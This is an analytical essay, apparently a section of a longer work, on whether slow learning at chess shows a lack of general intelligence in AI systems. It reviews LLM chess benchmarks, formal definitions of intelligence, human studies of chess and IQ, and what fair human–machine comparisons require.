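Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is a benchmark of 100 new positions, each with a single best move. Epoch AI generated the positions by computer from games that began with random moves, so memorised openings are little help. Five people rated 1700 to 2400 tried about 20 puzzles each and got 40% to 75% right. When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, the best model scored below 40%.

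*LLM CHESS* (2025) reported that only one of the models it tested, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average Chess.com user, who is rated 611. *ChessArena* (Liu, 2026) reported that none of 13 language models could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and that some lost to random play.

Progress has been quick, though. o3 won the first chess exhibition on Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform where AI models play each other, as Chessdom reported. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, then ran a larger competition with the leading models of February 2026, in which each pair played 40 games. The models received the position and the moves so far as text, without a list of legal moves. A model lost the game if it failed four times in a row to name a legal move. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished 316 rating points ahead of o3, which would be expected to score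 about 14 points in 100 games against it. The weakest model's rating is set to zero, so the ratings do not show how the models compare with people.

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) make the latest comparison with people in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. In October they estimated each model's rating on the scale of Lichess, a free chess website, from 32 games against programs of known strength. Their system, QUEEN, connects a small language model to a network that already plays chess extremely well. The last column applies the Elo formula to a match against a typical FIDE master.

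| Player | Rating on the Lichess scale | Expected points in 100 games against the median FIDE master |
|---|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 | 82 |
| QUEEN | 2697 | 79 |
| Median international master | 2560 | 63 |
| Median FIDE master | 2470 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 2 |

These estimates are rough because each is based on only 32 games. But a general language model that can score almost a fifth of the points against a FIDE master is a much better player than most people who have read a few chess books. Newer models probably explain most of the difference from the earlier tests, although the websites' rating scales also differ.

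### Books, or millions of recorded games?

These ratings do not show that machines can learn chess from books, because language models also train on huge numbers of recorded games. Lichess alone offers billions of games for download. Developers rarely publish their exact training data, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of a model's skill comes from explanations and how much from game records.

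Game records are clearly enough to produce strong play. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a model of the same general type as a language model, trained on chess data, reached an estimated rating of 2630. It also gives an estimate of about 1750 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model that is much worse than o3 at almost everything. Yet that estimate is well above the level that most newer models reached in *LLM CHESS*. If chess strength came mainly from understanding explanations, better reasoners should be better players. More likely, GPT-3.5 Turbo had absorbed many game records, and the tests differed in how well they let a model use them.

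Other clues are ambiguous. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that all the models preferred the Sicilian Defence, but that opening is very popular in both books and databases. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, the Gemini models' written reasoning refers to pawn structure and king safety. Those ideas come from chess books, but a model can write about them without having used them to choose its move.

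If leading models have read most of the chess literature as well as the game records, a supporter of the argument from chess could say that losing to a typical FIDE master counts even more against them. But a language model gets most of its chess experience from predicting the next word of chess text, not from playing, whereas the masters in Buenos Aires spent more than half of their practice hours with other players. A person who had read every chess book but never played a game would probably do badly too.

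Bhaskar and colleagues came close to testing how much explanations help a reader with little background in chess. They took a small language model with little or no specific training in chess, drilled it on where pieces stand and how they move, and then trained it on GPT-5.6 Sol's written explanations of up to 15,000 positions. Its rating was 514, the lowest in the study and the same as that of another model that lost all 32 of its games. Training on the same explanations with the strong chess network attached produced a rating of 1782. As with the grandmasters, the explanations helped much more when the learner already had the patterns. But this language model was tiny by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about what a more capable one could learn.

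### An experiment with no chess in the training

A clean experiment would need a generally capable system trained without any chess material. A developer would have to remove chess rules, books, game records and commentary from the training text, along with any fiction that explains how the pieces move. Text about other board games should stay, because human beginners know other games too. The developer could check for leaks by asking the finished model to explain chess terms such as castling.

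The model and a group of adults who had never played would then get the same explanation of the rules. Half of the people and some copies of the model would also get the same few books. Every learner would play the same series of opponents, and the researchers would estimate each one's rating after every ten games. Comparing readers with non-readers would show how many games of practice the books replace for a person and for the model. The researchers should test the model both with the books in its input and after further training on them, since it might learn much better one way than the other.

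If the model reached the level of an average tournament player after about as many games as the people needed, premise 2 would be false for machines that can read. If it needed thousands more games with the same books, the objection that people learn from other people's games would not refute the premise.

Training a leading model from scratch just to keep chess out of it would be very expensive, and nobody seems to have done it. It would be cheaper to invent a game as deep as chess, let a program master it through self-play, and have good teachers write a textbook based on its games. The training data would need no filtering, because no text about the game would exist. Schut and colleagues have shown that people can learn from such a program. The hard part would be writing a good book for beginners, since the teachers would lack the centuries that chess teachers have had to find out what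 beginners get wrong.

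## Whether learning efficiency is part of general intelligence

If researchers ran that experiment and the model needed a thousand times as many games as people did, this would show that it learns chess less efficiently than they do. To conclude that it is less intelligent, the researchers would also need premise 4, that efficient learning is all or a large part of general intelligence.

Researchers disagree about whether learning efficiency is part of general intelligence because some define intelligence by what a system can do and others by how well it can learn. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter illustrate the choice by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts to new situations quickly but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid. The answer depends on whether we expect someone to manage a task immediately, after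 a little learning, or eventually. Legg and Hutter think that managing a hard task immediately mostly shows experience. Managing it eventually may not take much intelligence either, since trying a vast number of solutions can work.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet's definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* is the strongest version of premise 4. He argues that developers can "buy" skill at almost any task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill by itself tells us little about intelligence. He measures how efficiently a system turns its knowledge and experience into new skills:

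intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)].

In symbols, slightly simplified, this is

*I* = average over *T* of [*ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*)].

*T* is a task, *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and *ω* is the value we place on solving it. *C* is a curriculum, one possible sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training. The sum runs over the curricula that lead to success, each weighted by its probability *p*(*C*), so a learner that succeeds half the time gets about half the score.

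The other three quantities are defined relative to the shortest computer program that solves the task. Priors (*P*) are the share of that program that the learner's starting state already contains. Generalisation difficulty (*GD*) is the share that is still missing if we combine the starting state with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. Both run from 0 to 1. Experience (*E*) is the relevant new information that the learner receives, divided by the length of the program. It can be much larger than 1, because information that the learner fails to absorb counts again each time the learner receives it.

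Two hypothetical learners face a new board game. The shortest program that plays it well is 1,000 bits long. Both learners start with 200 relevant bits and the practice games supply 300 more, so they have to work out the other 500 by generalising. For both, *P* is 0.2 and *GD* is 0.5. We can set value and skill to 1 and assume both learners always succeed.

The quick learner absorbs everything the first time, so *E* is 0.3 and its score is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The slow learner needs to see each piece of information ten times, so *E* is 3 and its score is 0.5 / (0.2 + 3), or about 0.16.

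The argument from chess counts every game, but in Chollet's formula, games that teach nothing new add nothing to *E*. The formula also gives a low score to a system whose skill is mostly built in. If the starting state already contains 95% of the solution, *GD* can be at most 0.05, and the score can't be much higher than 0.05 however quickly the system learns the rest.

Chollet offers this definition as a useful goal for research, not as the only correct one. He turned it into a benchmark called ARC, in which each puzzle gives a few worked examples of a rule and the solver must work out the next case. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, report that the benchmark also treats computing cost as part of the result. Chollet's formula covers only information, so a system that learns from three examples by running computers for a week would count as efficient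 under the formula but less so on the benchmark.

### Universal intelligence and the value of speed

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game. Their measure is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

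The formula does not directly measure how fast an agent learns. Legg and Hutter discuss this problem using two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step. The other explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps, the quick agent leads 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at step 640 and then stays ahead, so which agent has the higher total depends on when we stop counting.

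They solve this by allowing only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment has its own schedule of rewards. In one of their examples, the agent earns 2^(−*k*) at step *k* if its action differs from the previous one. An agent that works this out after ten steps has missed 99.9% of the possible reward. But another environment could give all its reward after the millionth step, and a slow learner would lose nothing.

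Universal intelligence therefore rewards fast learning, but only where delay reduces the agent's total reward. Unlike Chollet's measure, it doesn't penalize an agent for its priors, so a designer could raise an agent's score by building in good strategies for the simplest environments, which carry the most weight.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification.

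Games that people make for each other might be a more practical set of environments than Legg and Hutter's, most of which nobody would build or enjoy. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes to measure general intelligence by how well a system learns to play any such game, compared with people who get the same amount of play. Limiting the amount of play also makes learning speed count directly.

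### Judging by what a system can do

Other researchers define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by capabilities and ignore how a system got them. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems by performance and generality. Performance ranges from "emerging", about as good as an unskilled person, to "superhuman", better than everyone. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, regardless of how much training it needed.

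They do require a general system to be able to learn new skills, because nobody can prepare it in advance for every possible use. But they don't require it to learn efficiently, and they don't say how few examples it should need.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticize this scheme for treating systems as either narrow or general. They propose five levels based on how many different tasks a system has mastered. This scale might give some credit to a method like AlphaZero's, which learned three games.

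More recent frameworks treat learning as a separate ability. Burnell and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the levels of AGI, divide general intelligence into ten faculties. One is learning, which includes learning from rewards, from watching others and from practice. For each faculty, they would report the share of adults that a system outperforms. People and systems get the same instructions and examples, so a system that needs thousands of examples would do badly on learning when people can manage with five. Efficiency therefore affects the score, even though the definition is about what a system can do.

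*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten components, including the ability to keep learning and storing new information. A system that could do everything except this would score 90% and would not qualify as AGI.

Finally, some researchers object to the word "general" itself. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that no system with finite resources can be good at everything, and that people are specialised too. They would aim for systems that can learn to outperform people at anything important, and would judge them by how quickly they adapt to a new task and how many tasks they can learn. One advantage is that we can measure speed of adaptation, whereas testing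 everything a system can do would need an endless supply of benchmarks.

### A chess specialist and a slow generalist

Two imaginary machines show how much these definitions differ. The chess specialist has a lot of chess knowledge built in and masters the game after ten games, but it can't learn anything else. The slow generalist needs a million examples for each skill, which in chess means a million games, but it can learn any skill, and its owners can copy it for free.

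| How we judge them | Chess specialist | Slow generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Games needed to master chess | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| *On the Measure of Intelligence* | At most 0.05 for chess, 0 for other tasks | About 1/60,000 for every task |
| *Universal Intelligence* | Very low | Probably higher, depending on how early environments pay |
| Morris and colleagues | Narrow AI | Possibly AGI, once it has trained on most tasks |
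| Burnell and colleagues | Below the median adult almost everywhere | Strong on most faculties, very weak on learning |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | About 0% | Perhaps 80–90% |

The first row shows the comparison used in the argument from chess, and the specialist wins easily. Hardly anyone would call the specialist more generally intelligent, so the number of games can't be enough on its own to measure general intelligence.

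The figures for Chollet's formula depend on some assumptions. In the slow generalist's row, the priors and generalisation difficulty are the same as in the board-game example, and a quick learner would need only ten of the generalist's million examples. The generalist therefore receives each piece of information 100,000 times, which makes *E* 30,000. The specialist's score for chess is averaged with zeros for everything else. If we tested both machines on fewer than 3,000 equally valuable tasks, the specialist could still score higher, even though it can learn only one of them. Chollet could reply that a truly general test would include far more tasks.

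Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue, a real chess specialist, below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment. They add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it. The slow generalist should also beat the specialist on their measure, because it need not do worse than random before it has learned anything, and outside chess the specialist presumably does no better than random.

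Even a definition based on capabilities could count against the slow generalist. Morris and colleagues want a benchmark that testers keep adding new tasks to. The slow generalist would fail each new task until someone gave it a million examples, while many people would succeed after a short explanation.

### A short life and a single brain

The best argument against premise 4 is that people learn quickly because they have to. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of human intelligence to three limits: people have little time, one brain each, and no way to copy what they know directly into another brain. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived, and even a long life contains less than a million hours of experience.

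Machines don't have the same limits as people. Developers can often get more data if they can pay for it, and they can copy what one system learns to others. Griffiths compares how people and computers solve a Rubik's cube. Computers have found a solution of at most 20 moves for every starting position, and they can store these solutions in an enormous table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet, whereas no person could memorise the table. Learning from few examples may similarly be a way for people to cope with limited data, and a machine without that limit could be intelligent in a different way.

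Patel, who treats sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence, concedes much of this. In the essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagines a person who must read all the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to become a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, because the reading would take far longer than a career. A company can train a model this way because the model reads in parallel and the training is spread across all its copies. If a million copies use a skill that took a million examples to learn, the training amounts to one example per copy.

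This shows that slow learners can be very useful, but not that they are intelligent, since a pocket calculator is useful too. Still, it undermines a common reason for caring about premise 4, the assumption that a machine has to learn efficiently before it can do much of the work that people do.

### When there are only ten examples

Copying spreads only what at least one copy has already learned, so it doesn't help when a situation is new to everyone. Doctors who see the first ten patients with an unknown disease have to decide what to do based on those ten cases, and a machine that needs a million cases to learn can't help them in time.

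Griffiths gives less dramatic examples. Data is very limited in parts of particle physics and cosmology, and new users may give up on software that takes too long to learn their habits. People also expect others to learn about as fast as people do. Patel thinks some jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from anything in a model's training data, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. If Patel is right, ordinary work requires efficient learning, as emergencies do.

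Learning from a few examples is itself a skill, so a slow generalist, which can acquire any skill given enough examples, should be able to acquire that one. After a million examples of learning quickly, it would no longer be slow. Griffiths describes research on this idea, called metalearning, in which a system learns from experience what kinds of solutions to expect. Language models already do something similar when they pick up a new notation from one example. Their marginal sample efficiency, measured on the new task alone, can therefore be good even though their total sample efficiency, which also counts their training data, is poor.

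If the slow generalist could not learn to learn quickly, it would be unable to acquire at least one important skill, so it would not be fully general. This supports the weaker reading of premise 4, that efficient learning is a large part of general intelligence. However, the argument concerns only marginal efficiency, meaning how little data a machine needs to learn each new skill. A machine that used an enormous amount of data to become a quick learner would still meet this requirement.

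### What the definitions imply about chess

Chess is an odd place to look for this kind of efficiency, because self-play never leaves a program short of examples.

Taken literally, Chollet's formula hardly applies to mastering chess. It depends on the length of the shortest solution, not on how long that solution takes to run, and a very short program could play perfect chess by searching every line to its end, though it would never finish in practice. Once a person or a program knows the rules, almost nothing is left to learn in this sense. Chollet suggests that others could add computing time or energy to the formula, which would make AlphaZero's millions of games matter much more. He would also leave chess out of a fair test, because some people have trained for it.

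His definition also implies that we should judge AlphaZero's training method rather than its finished network. The network is only a product of learning, and the intelligence, if there is any, belongs to the method that produced it.

Chess is one of infinitely many environments in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which gives simpler environments more weight. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, its weight would be 2^(−1000), so slow learning in chess would make practically no difference to the score. Slow learning in very simple environments would matter far more.

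Morris and colleagues list AlphaZero as a superhuman narrow AI. They would presumably do the same if it had learned chess in ten games, since it would still play only chess. On their view, the argument from chess is right that AlphaZero lacks general intelligence, but the reason is that it is narrow, not that it learned slowly. In the two frameworks with ten parts, a language model that learned chess more slowly than people from the same lessons might lose points for learning, but its other scores would not change.

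Goldfeder and colleagues would judge a learner partly by how long it takes to learn, and AlphaZero needed nine hours while the Buenos Aires masters needed about 11,000. They also doubt that chess shows people to be general learners. Magnus Carlsen, they say, is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers play far better. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues fairly answer that nobody has enough of these, but neither do machines.

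Patel's definition, which measures intelligence by how much data a learner needs to become fluent in a given domain, best fits the argument from chess. By that standard, AlphaZero's 44 million games count against it. But KnightCap, which reached about master strength in 308 games, would be more intelligent than a typical human master, unless we also consider its built-in knowledge.

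## What fast learning in one domain shows about others

Patel's definition measures intelligence one domain at a time, so we can't yet infer from KnightCap's 308 games how fast it would learn anything else. Premise 5, that efficiency in one narrow domain indicates efficiency in general, is meant to fill this gap. It is more true of people than of machines, but even in people the link is weaker than chess's reputation suggests.

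### The fruit fly of artificial intelligence

Early AI researchers hoped that chess would show them how thinking works in general. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces the idea back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who argued in 1950 that a good chess program would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. In 1965 Alexander Kronrod, a Soviet mathematician who had to justify using expensive computer time on chess, called the game the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of AI.

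John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, liked the comparison between chess and fruit flies. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) pointed out to people who wanted more practical research that geneticists study fruit flies because they breed in two weeks and thousands fit in a bottle. Chess could be a similarly convenient way to study thought.

McCarthy's *AI as Sport* (1997), published soon after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, argues that computer chess had mostly not advanced the understanding of intelligence. It compares the field to genetics if researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies. Early programs looked only at promising moves, as people do, and one Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a similar position. Programmers dropped both methods because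 examining every move won more games. People also divide the board into parts and think about each separately. McCarthy expected that on a board four times as wide, people would play almost as well as before, but programs would be unable to search deeply.

An endgame position from McCarthy's 1989 talk shows how differently people and programs can find the same move. White's king has to walk around some pawns to capture one of them. A person can see that Black's king must stay near another pawn to stop it from becoming a queen, so Black can't prevent the walk, however long it is. The programs at that year's computer chess championship also found the right move, in three to twenty seconds, by searching possible continuations.

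AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016 without being programmed to divide the board, which McCarthy had thought Go programs would have to learn to do. Its network may have learned something similar by itself, but its success makes it risky to assume that a game requires human methods.

Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that also work for other things. A program's designers can build in the knowledge or generate millions of practice games, and neither requires the program to have any ability outside chess. Deep Blue won because of its engineers' general intelligence, not its own.

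This also answers a common complaint, known as the AI effect, that critics stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chollet thinks the critics had a good reason to change their minds, because they had assumed the machine would need the abilities people use and then found it did not.

Although Chollet's argument is about skill and premise 5 is about learning speed, engineers can build either into a system. KnightCap learned from so few games because its programmers had already chosen the features that matter in chess.

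### How closely chess goes with intelligence in people

*The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants to measure how chess skill correlates with four broad abilities: reasoning about new problems, knowledge gained from experience, short-term memory and mental speed. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.25 and averaged 0.24, so each ability accounts for about 6% of the variation in chess skill.

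A correlation of 0.24 gives a weak prediction of general ability. If a player is better than about 98% of others, or two standard deviations above average, our best guess is that their general ability is about half a standard deviation, or roughly 7 IQ points, above the average player's. Knowing how well someone plays reduces the typical error of such a guess by only 3%.

Across studies that used a full IQ test, the average correlation between IQ and chess skill was only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. That average comes from six results, including a correlation of −0.51 in an elite group of young players. Without that result, the average is 0.24.

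The correlation between reasoning and chess skill was 0.32 in children and teenagers but only 0.11 in adults, and 0.32 in unranked players but 0.14 in ranked ones. One possible reason is that experts rely on stored patterns and need less general reasoning. Another is that ranked players in these studies differed less in strength than chess players usually do, which lowers any correlation. The standard correction for this would raise 0.14 to about 0.19, so the narrower range of skill explains only a small part of the difference. Burgoyne and colleagues also warn that they can't separate age from experience, because all the adults were ranked and most of the children were not.

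Beginners are the most relevant group for premise 5 because they have had little time to practise, so differences in their skill mostly show who learns quickly. In one study included in the analysis, De Bruin and colleagues asked 21 children who had just started chess to predict the best move in a game. The children's results correlated at 0.47 with their IQ scores, which is a fairly strong link, but with so few children the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.75.

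In the early 20th century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He suggested that a single general ability contributes to performance on all of them. If so, fast progress in chess is a sign of an ability that also helps with other mental tasks.

### Does chess make people smarter?

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability. Smarter people may be more likely to take up chess, or chess may make people smarter. If chess did improve general ability, learning it would show something about other domains because some of the learning would carry over to them. Psychologists call it far transfer when training in one domain improves performance in another that is only loosely related.

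Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, pooled 24 studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren. Children who had lessons scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on average than the others, enough to move a child from the middle of a class of 30 past about four classmates. The advantage was 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in reading and writing.

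However, most of the studies compared chess players with children who simply continued their normal lessons. A new activity with an enthusiastic teacher may raise scores whatever the activity is. Good experiments therefore include an active control group, which gets something equally new. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, report that only one of the chess studies had such a group, and that it found an advantage of 0.10. They had many more studies of music lessons and memory training, where the benefit almost disappeared in the better comparisons:

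| Training | Advantage over children who did nothing special | Advantage over an active control group |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Sala and Gobet then ran two experiments of their own in Italian schools, reported in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017). In one, 233 children had 25 hours of chess, 25 hours of checkers or only their usual lessons. On a six-question mathematics test, adjusted for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64, the checkers group 1.75 and the others 1.83. Differences this small could easily be chance. In the other experiment, with 52 children, one class had chess in place of some mathematics and science lessons, another had Go, and a third kept its normal lessons. The chess class averaged 2.30, the Go class 1.63 and the third class 2.60. This is weak evidence, since there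 was only one class of each kind, but it gives no reason to replace mathematics lessons with chess.

The largest trial, reported by Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2018) in *Does Teaching Children How to Play Cognitively Demanding Games Improve Their Educational Attainment?*, also found no effect. It studied more than 4,000 children in England and tested mathematics, reading and science. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools*, the children had 30 hours of lessons from an experienced player and took the tests a year after the lessons ended, so the trial would have missed a benefit that faded within a year. But it found no effect even though it had no active control group, which meant that enthusiasm alone could have made chess look useful.

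A more recent trial, *Can Chess Improve Math Skills?* (2026), used 32 weekly lessons that explicitly connected chess to patterns, geometry and graphs. The benefit across its 42 classrooms just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even if the benefit is real, it would not be far transfer, because the lessons covered some of the mathematics in the tests.

The link between chess and intelligence therefore probably exists mostly because able people are more likely to play chess and become good at it. The lessons in these trials lasted at most a few dozen hours, and becoming a master takes thousands, so the trials did not test the effects of years of serious play. But expertise usually becomes more specialised as it grows. Doctors' expertise carries over only partly between cardiology and neurology, and chess players lose some of their advantage outside the openings they specialise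 in.

### The same speed in a person and a program

A fast start in chess is evidence that a learner is good at learning in general if good general learners start fast more often than other learners do. By Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence depends on how many times more often they do.

In a group of 1,000 people, we can call the 200 with the highest general ability good general learners. If general ability had nothing to do with chess, 40 of them would be among the 200 fastest chess learners. With a correlation of 0.24, and assuming that both abilities follow a bell curve, the number is about 60. Knowing only that someone learned chess quickly therefore raises the chance that they are a good general learner from 20% to about 30%. The 0.24 is the correlation between general ability and chess skill, which stands in here for the correlation with learning speed because nobody seems to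 have measured that as thoroughly.

Now suppose that 1,000 programs were designed to learn chess quickly, and that 200 of them again use a method that would learn most other things quickly too. Because the designers kept working until their programs did well at chess, perhaps 90% of these 200 learn it fast, and so do 85% of the other 800. That makes 180 + 680 = 860 fast learners, of which 180, or 21%, are good general learners, barely more than the 20% among all 1,000 programs.

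The last row of the table shows a program that nobody prepared for chess, such as the proposed experiment's language model, whose training text contains no chess. The percentages for both kinds of program are guesses, chosen to illustrate the reasoning.

| Learner | Learns chess fast if it is a good general learner | Learns chess fast if it is not | Chance that it is a good general learner, before and after we see it learn chess fast |
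|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30% | 17.5% | 20% → 30% |
| Program built for chess | 90% | 85% | 20% → 21% |
| Program that nobody prepared for chess | 50% | 5% | 20% → 71% |

A starting chance of 20% is far too high for a program built for chess, but using the same figure for all three makes it easier to compare the effect of the evidence. The unprepared program has nothing specific to chess to rely on, so it would need some broader ability to learn the game quickly. Fast learning would be stronger evidence of general ability in this program than in a person, because machines range from having no general ability to having a great deal, while almost everyone can learn a wide range of things. Learning chess quickly only suggests that a person is somewhat better at learning in general than other people.

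### Slow at chess, good at other things

The argument from chess reverses premise 5 by inferring a lack of general ability from slow learning. This inference doesn't work well for people. With the same correlation of 0.24, about 23 of the 200 slowest chess learners would be in the top fifth for general ability, and more than a third would be above average.

In the elite group of young players with the correlation of −0.51, those with higher IQs tended to be weaker players. Burgoyne and colleagues also mention a 1927 study that found no difference in general intelligence between eight grandmasters and non-players. Both groups were small, but they illustrate how little you can tell about a person's other abilities from their chess skill.

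Age is another example. In Buenos Aires, chess players who started late had lower ratings than early starters with the same amount of practice. Even if adults learn chess more slowly than children, that doesn't mean they lack general intelligence.

How much slow learning shows about a machine depends on why it was slow. AlphaZero's designers had no reason to limit the number of games it played, so a more general method might have used just as many, and its 44 million games are little evidence about its general ability. Slow learning would be stronger evidence against general ability, though far from proof, in a program that nobody had prepared for chess. If the guesses in the table are right, 100 of the 200 good general learners and 760 of the other 800 programs would be slow, so a slow program's chance of being a good general learner would fall from 20% to about 12%.

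Language models can also be weak at chess and strong in other domains. GPT-5.6 Sol would lose heavily to a typical FIDE master, but Patel says its successor, GPT-6, could solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Few people would expect a mathematician that good to play chess well without practice, and we should be just as careful about assuming it of machines.

### How many domains?

A good test of general ability covers many domains, because a method built for one of them is no help with the others. But if engineers know the domains in advance, they can build a method for each. In the 1960s, for example, Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind used in intelligence tests, using a method he had worked out himself. Chollet therefore asks for tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen before.

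For people, we can use the correlation between chess and general ability to estimate how many domains a test of general ability would need. If each domain had a correlation of 0.24 with general ability, as chess does, and the domains had nothing else in common, a person's average result across 17 of them would account for about half the variation in general ability, compared with 6% for chess alone. Reaching a correlation of 0.9 would take 70 domains. Real intelligence tests need far fewer tasks because psychologists choose ones that are more closely linked to general ability than chess is.

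For a machine, we want to know what share of all domains it can learn quickly. If that share is *s*, the chance that it succeeds in all of *n* domains picked at random is *s*^*n*. A machine that can quickly learn only one domain in 20 has a 5% chance of passing a test in one domain, but about one chance in 10 trillion of passing tests in ten. The table shows the smallest share that would give a 5% chance of success in every domain tested.

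| Domains tested, all learned quickly | Smallest share of all domains that we can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

Fast learning in ten unrelated domains would therefore be good evidence that a machine can learn most things quickly, and in about 30 it would be strong evidence. The calculation assumes that the domains are a random sample of everything we care about, which is hard to get. It also requires the machine to learn quickly in every domain, which many people would not manage either. A fairer test would compare the machine's successes and failures with those of people given the same tasks.

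The domains also have to be very different. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 that learning carries over between two domains to the extent that the domains share elements. Chess, shogi and Go share many elements, including two players who take turns, exact rules and a board that both players can see. AlphaZero's success at all three is therefore only slightly stronger evidence of general intelligence than success at one would be.

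## Tests that give people and machines the same unfamiliar game

To measure how quickly machines learn in general, researchers need games that are new to both people and machines, played under similar conditions. Two tests from 2026 come close to meeting these conditions. One uses small puzzle games that take minutes, and the other uses a complicated board game that takes hours. The best models were far behind people when each test appeared, but within months they had matched or passed the average player.

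### What has to be equal

People and programs that play the same game are often not doing the same task. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan et al., 2019) lists six ways in which a contest between them can be unequal. The two sides may get different information or act on it in different ways, as when a program reads exact positions from a game's memory while a person looks at a screen and moves a mouse. They may also differ in practice, knowledge of the game, computing power and general knowledge of the world. The paper concludes that only a machine equivalent to a flesh-and-blood person could compete on completely fair terms, so researchers have to decide which differences matter for their question.

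The result also depends on which people the machine is compared with. DeepMind called its early Atari programs "human-level" after comparing them with a professional games tester who had practiced each game for about two hours. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff and colleagues (2019) used human world records instead and argued that earlier claims of superhuman play might be wrong. They also warned that small changes in the settings, such as how long a game may last, can greatly affect a program's results.

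*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes three ways to make sure a low score reflects a lack of competence and not the conditions of the test. Researchers can put a machine's limits on people, put human limits on the machine, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For example, removing the visual clues from a platform game puts people closer to the position of a program that has never seen a ladder.

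A fair comparison of learning speed should therefore match people and machines on information, interface, practice, goal, resources, and kind of learner, but the usual chess comparison matches them on none of these.

| What should be equal | A person learning chess | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Rules, books and advice | Rules only |
| Interface | Sees a board and moves the pieces | Receives exact numbers and never makes an illegal move |
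| Practice beforehand | Years of other games and of everyday life | None |
| Goal | Usually enjoyment, sometimes mastery | The strongest possible play, with no reason to save games |
| Resources | One brain, for months or years | More than 5,000 chips, for nine hours |
| Kind of learner | An imagined beginner with a few books, or a master | A program that ended far above any master |

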